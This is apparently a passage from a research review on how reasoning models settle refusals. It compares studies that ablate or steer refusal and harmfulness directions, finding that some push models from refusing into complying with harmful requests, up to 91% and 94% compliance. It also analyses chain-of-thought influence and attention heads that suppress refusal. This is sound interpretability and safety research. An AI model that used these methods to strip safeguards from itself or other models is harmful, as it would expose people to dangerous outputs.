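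These figures conflict with other results on the same models. Yamaguchi and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 60.0% to 8.5% with a single end-of-prompt direction, whereas Winninger's direction had almost no effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen3-14B's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91% by ablating one direction. They first tried many layers and token positions to find where ablation worked best.

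The selection method probably explains much of the difference. Winninger used only the last token and chose the layers where a classifier most accurately separated harmful from harmless prompts. Removing the difference between the two groups at such a layer may not change the model's behaviour. The studies also used different prompts, judges and definitions of success.

One direction is enough to remove most refusals in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. But in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, neither direction from the 2026 paper worked reliably on the 24 prompts that all four models refuse. This rules out only those two directions, so another single direction could still work on these prompts, though removing several at once might do better.

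## Is refusal settled in the activations, in the written reasoning, or in both?

Ablation changes both a model's activations and the chain of thought (CoT) it writes, so the ablation results don't show which of the two determines whether the model refuses. Repeated sampling shows how much the outcome depends on which CoT the model happens to write. A later experiment changed the activations while keeping the text fixed.

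### How much depends on the CoT

Yamaguchi and colleagues used their five CoTs per prompt and five answers per CoT to measure the CoT's influence. They added 500 borderline prompts for this test, for a total of 2,446, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers that follow a single CoT would vary as much as answers pooled from all five.

The measure of variation is the standard deviation σ of the StrongREJECT scores. Suppose a prompt has two CoTs, and every answer after CoT 1 scores 0 while every answer after CoT 2 scores 1. Within each CoT, σ = 0. The pooled scores have a mean of 0.5 and each lies 0.5 from it, so overall σ = 0.5, and all the variation comes from the choice of CoT. If half the answers after each CoT scored 0 and half scored 1, σ would be 0.5 both within each CoT and overall, and the choice of CoT would make no difference.

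The table shows the averages across prompts.

| Model | σ, same prompt | σ, same prompt and same CoT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the CoT had no influence, because small groups of scores tend to have smaller standard deviations. For example, if a prompt has 24 scores of 0 and a single 1, the pooled σ is √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.20. Four of the five CoTs have σ = 0 and the fifth has σ = √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the average σ within a CoT is 0.08. A single stray answer therefore produces a 60% drop, which makes the halving in the two DeepSeek models hard to interpret on its own. GPT-OSS-20B's drop of 93% is too large to explain this way.

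Some individual prompts give clearer evidence that the CoT affects whether the model refuses. In every model, answers to some prompts almost always agreed when they followed the same CoT, but different CoTs led to opposite outcomes. Suppose a model complied with such a prompt 40% of the time whatever the CoT. Five answers to the same CoT would all agree with probability 0.4⁵ + 0.6⁵ = 0.088, and this would happen for all five CoTs with probability 0.088⁵, or about 1 in 190,000.

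GPT-OSS-20B's average σ was only 0.045 out of a possible 0.5, though, so it treated most prompts the same way every time. That doesn't prove that it settled the outcome before the CoT. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide during the CoT and still reach the same result on every run.

### When the outcome settles

To find out which part of the CoT matters, the researchers cut CoTs off after each sentence in turn. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the CoT and an answer ten times. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each on 32 prompts drawn from those where the CoT had the most influence.

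In the Llama model, the spread of scores fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually over the whole CoT. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show that training is the cause.

The team then tested opening sentences directly. They started the Llama model's CoT with a single sentence the model had written earlier, and generated 15 completions from each such opening. The paper reports 28 openings for six prompts. Openings with nearly the same meaning could have opposite effects. For every prompt, at least one opening had a mean score of 0.00 and another scored 0.77 or more on average.

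The same openings had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its mean score fell on the same side of 0.5 as the Llama model's for 23 of the 28 openings, and it was more compliant than the Llama model on the other five. Both models may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1, their shared teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not try the openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself or on a model with a different teacher, so other explanations are still possible.

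Ri and colleagues found, on a much broader set of prompts, that whether the model would refuse was usually settled early. They cut CoTs at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then 4q(1 − q) is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. By the 20% cut, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, where a split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, settled more slowly in the 2026 paper, but on prompts selected because their outcomes varied, so the two results are compatible.

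Reasoning still has some influence on refusal in these models. When Ri and colleagues compared runs with and without reasoning, up to 30% of prompts switched between mostly refused and mostly answered. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

The wording of a CoT can mislead readers about when the outcome settles. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and found that about 74% of these switches came when the outcome was already close to certain. The first word of the CoT is also a poor guide to the outcome. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced which words a reasoning model favoured at each layer as it began its CoT. In the deep layers, words of agreement rose towards the top whether the model went on to refuse or comply.

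People do not predict the outcome well from the text either. Chan and colleagues asked seven graduate students to read CoTs and predict whether the answers would be safe. The students did worse than a linear probe trained on the activations from 100 examples, and so did GPT-4.1. The probe needed about half of the CoT to be reliable, which is later than the 20% that Ri and colleagues found. These figures don't conflict, because an outcome can be settled before a simple probe can detect it.

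Without intervention, a model computes its activations from the prompt and the CoT so far, so the probe's advantage does not show that the activations hold information missing from the text. Someone who read the prompt and CoT could in principle predict as well as the probe, but would need to know how this particular model responds to that text. For the same reason, fixing the CoT in the sampling test also fixed the activations at its tokens, so the test could not separate the effect of the text from the effect of the activations.

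### Changing the activations but not the text

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the activations and the CoT in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the model refused, and always took its most probable next token so that the same input gave the same output. They steered the model by subtracting a direction from the activations at one layer, across all tokens. In some runs they kept the original CoT and let the model write only a new answer. In others they removed the CoT or let the model rewrite it under steering. They also gave the rewritten CoT to the unsteered model.

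| CoT | Source of steering direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No steering | 0% |
| Original | End-of-prompt token | 39% |
| Original | End-of-CoT token | 43% |
| None | End-of-prompt token | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | End-of-prompt token | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No steering | 48% |

Changing only the activations produced 39% compliance, and changing only the text produced 48%. Even if the two changes worked on entirely different requests, that would account for only 87 requests. Making both changes worked on 94, so at least seven requests needed both. That count is approximate because Yang and colleagues report the best results across layers, and their main judge, a safety classifier, matched human labels on only 86% of 50 test answers. The larger differences are well beyond that uncertainty.

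The model computes new activations as it reads the new CoT, and these can carry the effect into the answer, so the 48% is not purely an effect of the text. Some requests might also have succeeded with any fresh CoT, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the 48%, since resampling alone gave a mean score of just 0.14 in the 2025 study.

Steering worked better without a CoT (70%) than with the original CoT (39%). Yang and colleagues conclude that the original CoT reinforces refusal and partly counteracts the steering. They do not report a run with neither a CoT nor steering, so we can't tell how much of the 70% comes from removing the CoT.

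### Why this end-of-prompt direction worked

In 2025, ablating an end-of-prompt direction in the same model gave a score of only 0.06. Yang and colleagues used a different contrast, intervention and measure of success.

They compared refused harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas the 2025 comparison used refused and answered harmful requests. Work on chat models suggests why this could matter. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template that follows it. Harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with other accepted requests at the end of the template.

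Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The second result is ambiguous, because "no" can also express a refusal. In a forum discussion of the paper, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may produce refusal words without a decision to refuse.

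*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of a medical model, found a similar separation between safety concerns and refusal. The researchers obtained "verbalized thoughts" while the model read a request and while it answered. During reading, safety concerns appeared for 11 of 14 requests that the model refused and for none of 20 benign requests, but they also appeared for the six harmful requests that it answered. Refusal language distinguished the refused requests from the answered ones only once the model was writing.

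The direction that Yang and colleagues used probably combines refusal with harmfulness, which the 2025 contrast mostly cancelled out. Subtracting it could lead the model to process a harmful request as harmless and write an ordinary, helpful CoT. This would explain why steering worked much better when the model could rewrite its reasoning.

The chat-model results also give a reason for doubt, because if the end of the template encodes refusal, contrasting refused with answered requests there should have revealed it. A reasoning model may differ because its template leads into a CoT rather than an answer. But Zhao and colleagues studied chat models, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether their direction changes judgements of harm.

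The type of intervention could matter as well. With r = μ − ν, subtracting r from an activation at the harmful mean μ gives

μ − r = ν,

which is exactly the harmless mean. Ablation instead sets the component along r to 0, wherever the harmless mean lies. If harmful requests averaged 5 along the direction and harmless ones −3, ablation would move a typical harmful request only to 0, while subtraction would take it all the way to −3.

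The difference in how success was measured is a less likely explanation. Yang and colleagues counted each answer as either compliance or refusal, whereas StrongREJECT gives vague answers a low score. Many vague answers could therefore count as compliance on the first measure but as failures on the second. But the end-of-prompt scores for this model in the 2026 paper had a mean of 0.294 and a standard deviation of 0.421, close to the maximum possible for that mean, 0.456. Most scores were therefore near 0 or 1, which suggests that the failures were mainly refusals.

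The prompts, sampling methods and layers differed too. Yang and colleagues and the 2026 paper both tried several layers, but neither compared contrasts or interventions with everything else held constant. The contrast seems the most likely explanation, and rerunning the 2025 ablation with a harmful-versus-harmless direction would test it.

### Does refusal collapse at the end of the CoT?

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) report a pattern that seems to contradict the idea that refusal is settled early. They trained a logistic-regression probe to recognise refusal from the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer. They then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and CoT, and called its output the refusal score.

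In models that often comply with harmful requests, including both DeepSeek distillations from the 2026 paper, the score rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the CoT. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. The researchers conclude that the less aligned models recognise a harmful request and intend to refuse it, but that something suppresses the refusal at the end.

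If that were right, the outcome could hardly have been settled in the first sentence. But the refusals in the probe's training data came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the other answers came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. A classifier can separate these groups by detecting harmfulness, refusal or both. A high score in the middle of a CoT may therefore mean only that the model is processing something harmful, whether or not it will comply.

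On this reading, the cliff can occur even if refusal or compliance is settled early. The harmfulness signal keeps the score high throughout the CoT, even if the model is already going to comply. At the final token, the activations also have to determine how the answer begins, and a helpful beginning lowers the score. The drop did not occur on benign requests with the same closing tokens, so those tokens alone do not cause it.

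The early separation that Ri and colleagues found between refused and answered cases doesn't settle the question, because their four main models include Phi-4-Reasoning, which has no cliff, and exclude both DeepSeek distillations. A more direct test would be to take a model with a cliff and train a separate probe at each position to distinguish refused from answered harmful requests. If these probes could predict compliance early in the CoT, the high refusal score there would not indicate an intention to refuse.

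Something does happen at the end of the CoT, however. Attention in each layer consists of many separate units, called heads, which copy different information from earlier tokens. Yin and colleagues took each head's contribution Δh to the residual stream at the cliff and passed it through the probe alone:

s = wᵀΔh + b

A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Setting the output of about 3% of heads to zero reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Before this change, the rate on JailbreakBench was about 32% in both DeepSeek distillations. The probe selected the heads, but a separate classifier judged the answers, so the fall is evidence that these heads affect behaviour.

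This does not show that the heads' normal function is to suppress refusal. A head can carry several kinds of information, and Yin and colleagues warn that removing one may damage other abilities or cause other parts of the model to compensate. They also found that cutting the CoT short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. The CoT therefore seems to contribute to compliance in these models. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, the original CoT supported refusal on requests that the model had refused.

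### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) steered the activations of a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B and also gave the model CoTs that did not match the prompt. It identified one direction for harmfulness before the reasoning begins, one for refusal, and one for a mismatch between the prompt and the CoT.

The refusal direction separated the two groups of examples best, but steering with it was unreliable because it made the model deliberate endlessly. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B caused a similar problem. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour more smoothly, although strong steering reduced the model's abilities.

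The mismatch direction affected how much the model relied on its own CoT. Steering one way made it comply abruptly, and steering the other way produced self-doubt and looping reasoning. Combining steering with a harmless CoT made the model comply with requests it had still refused under either change alone. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of joint effect in a much smaller, distilled model, so the dependence on both text and activations is probably not specific to distilled models.
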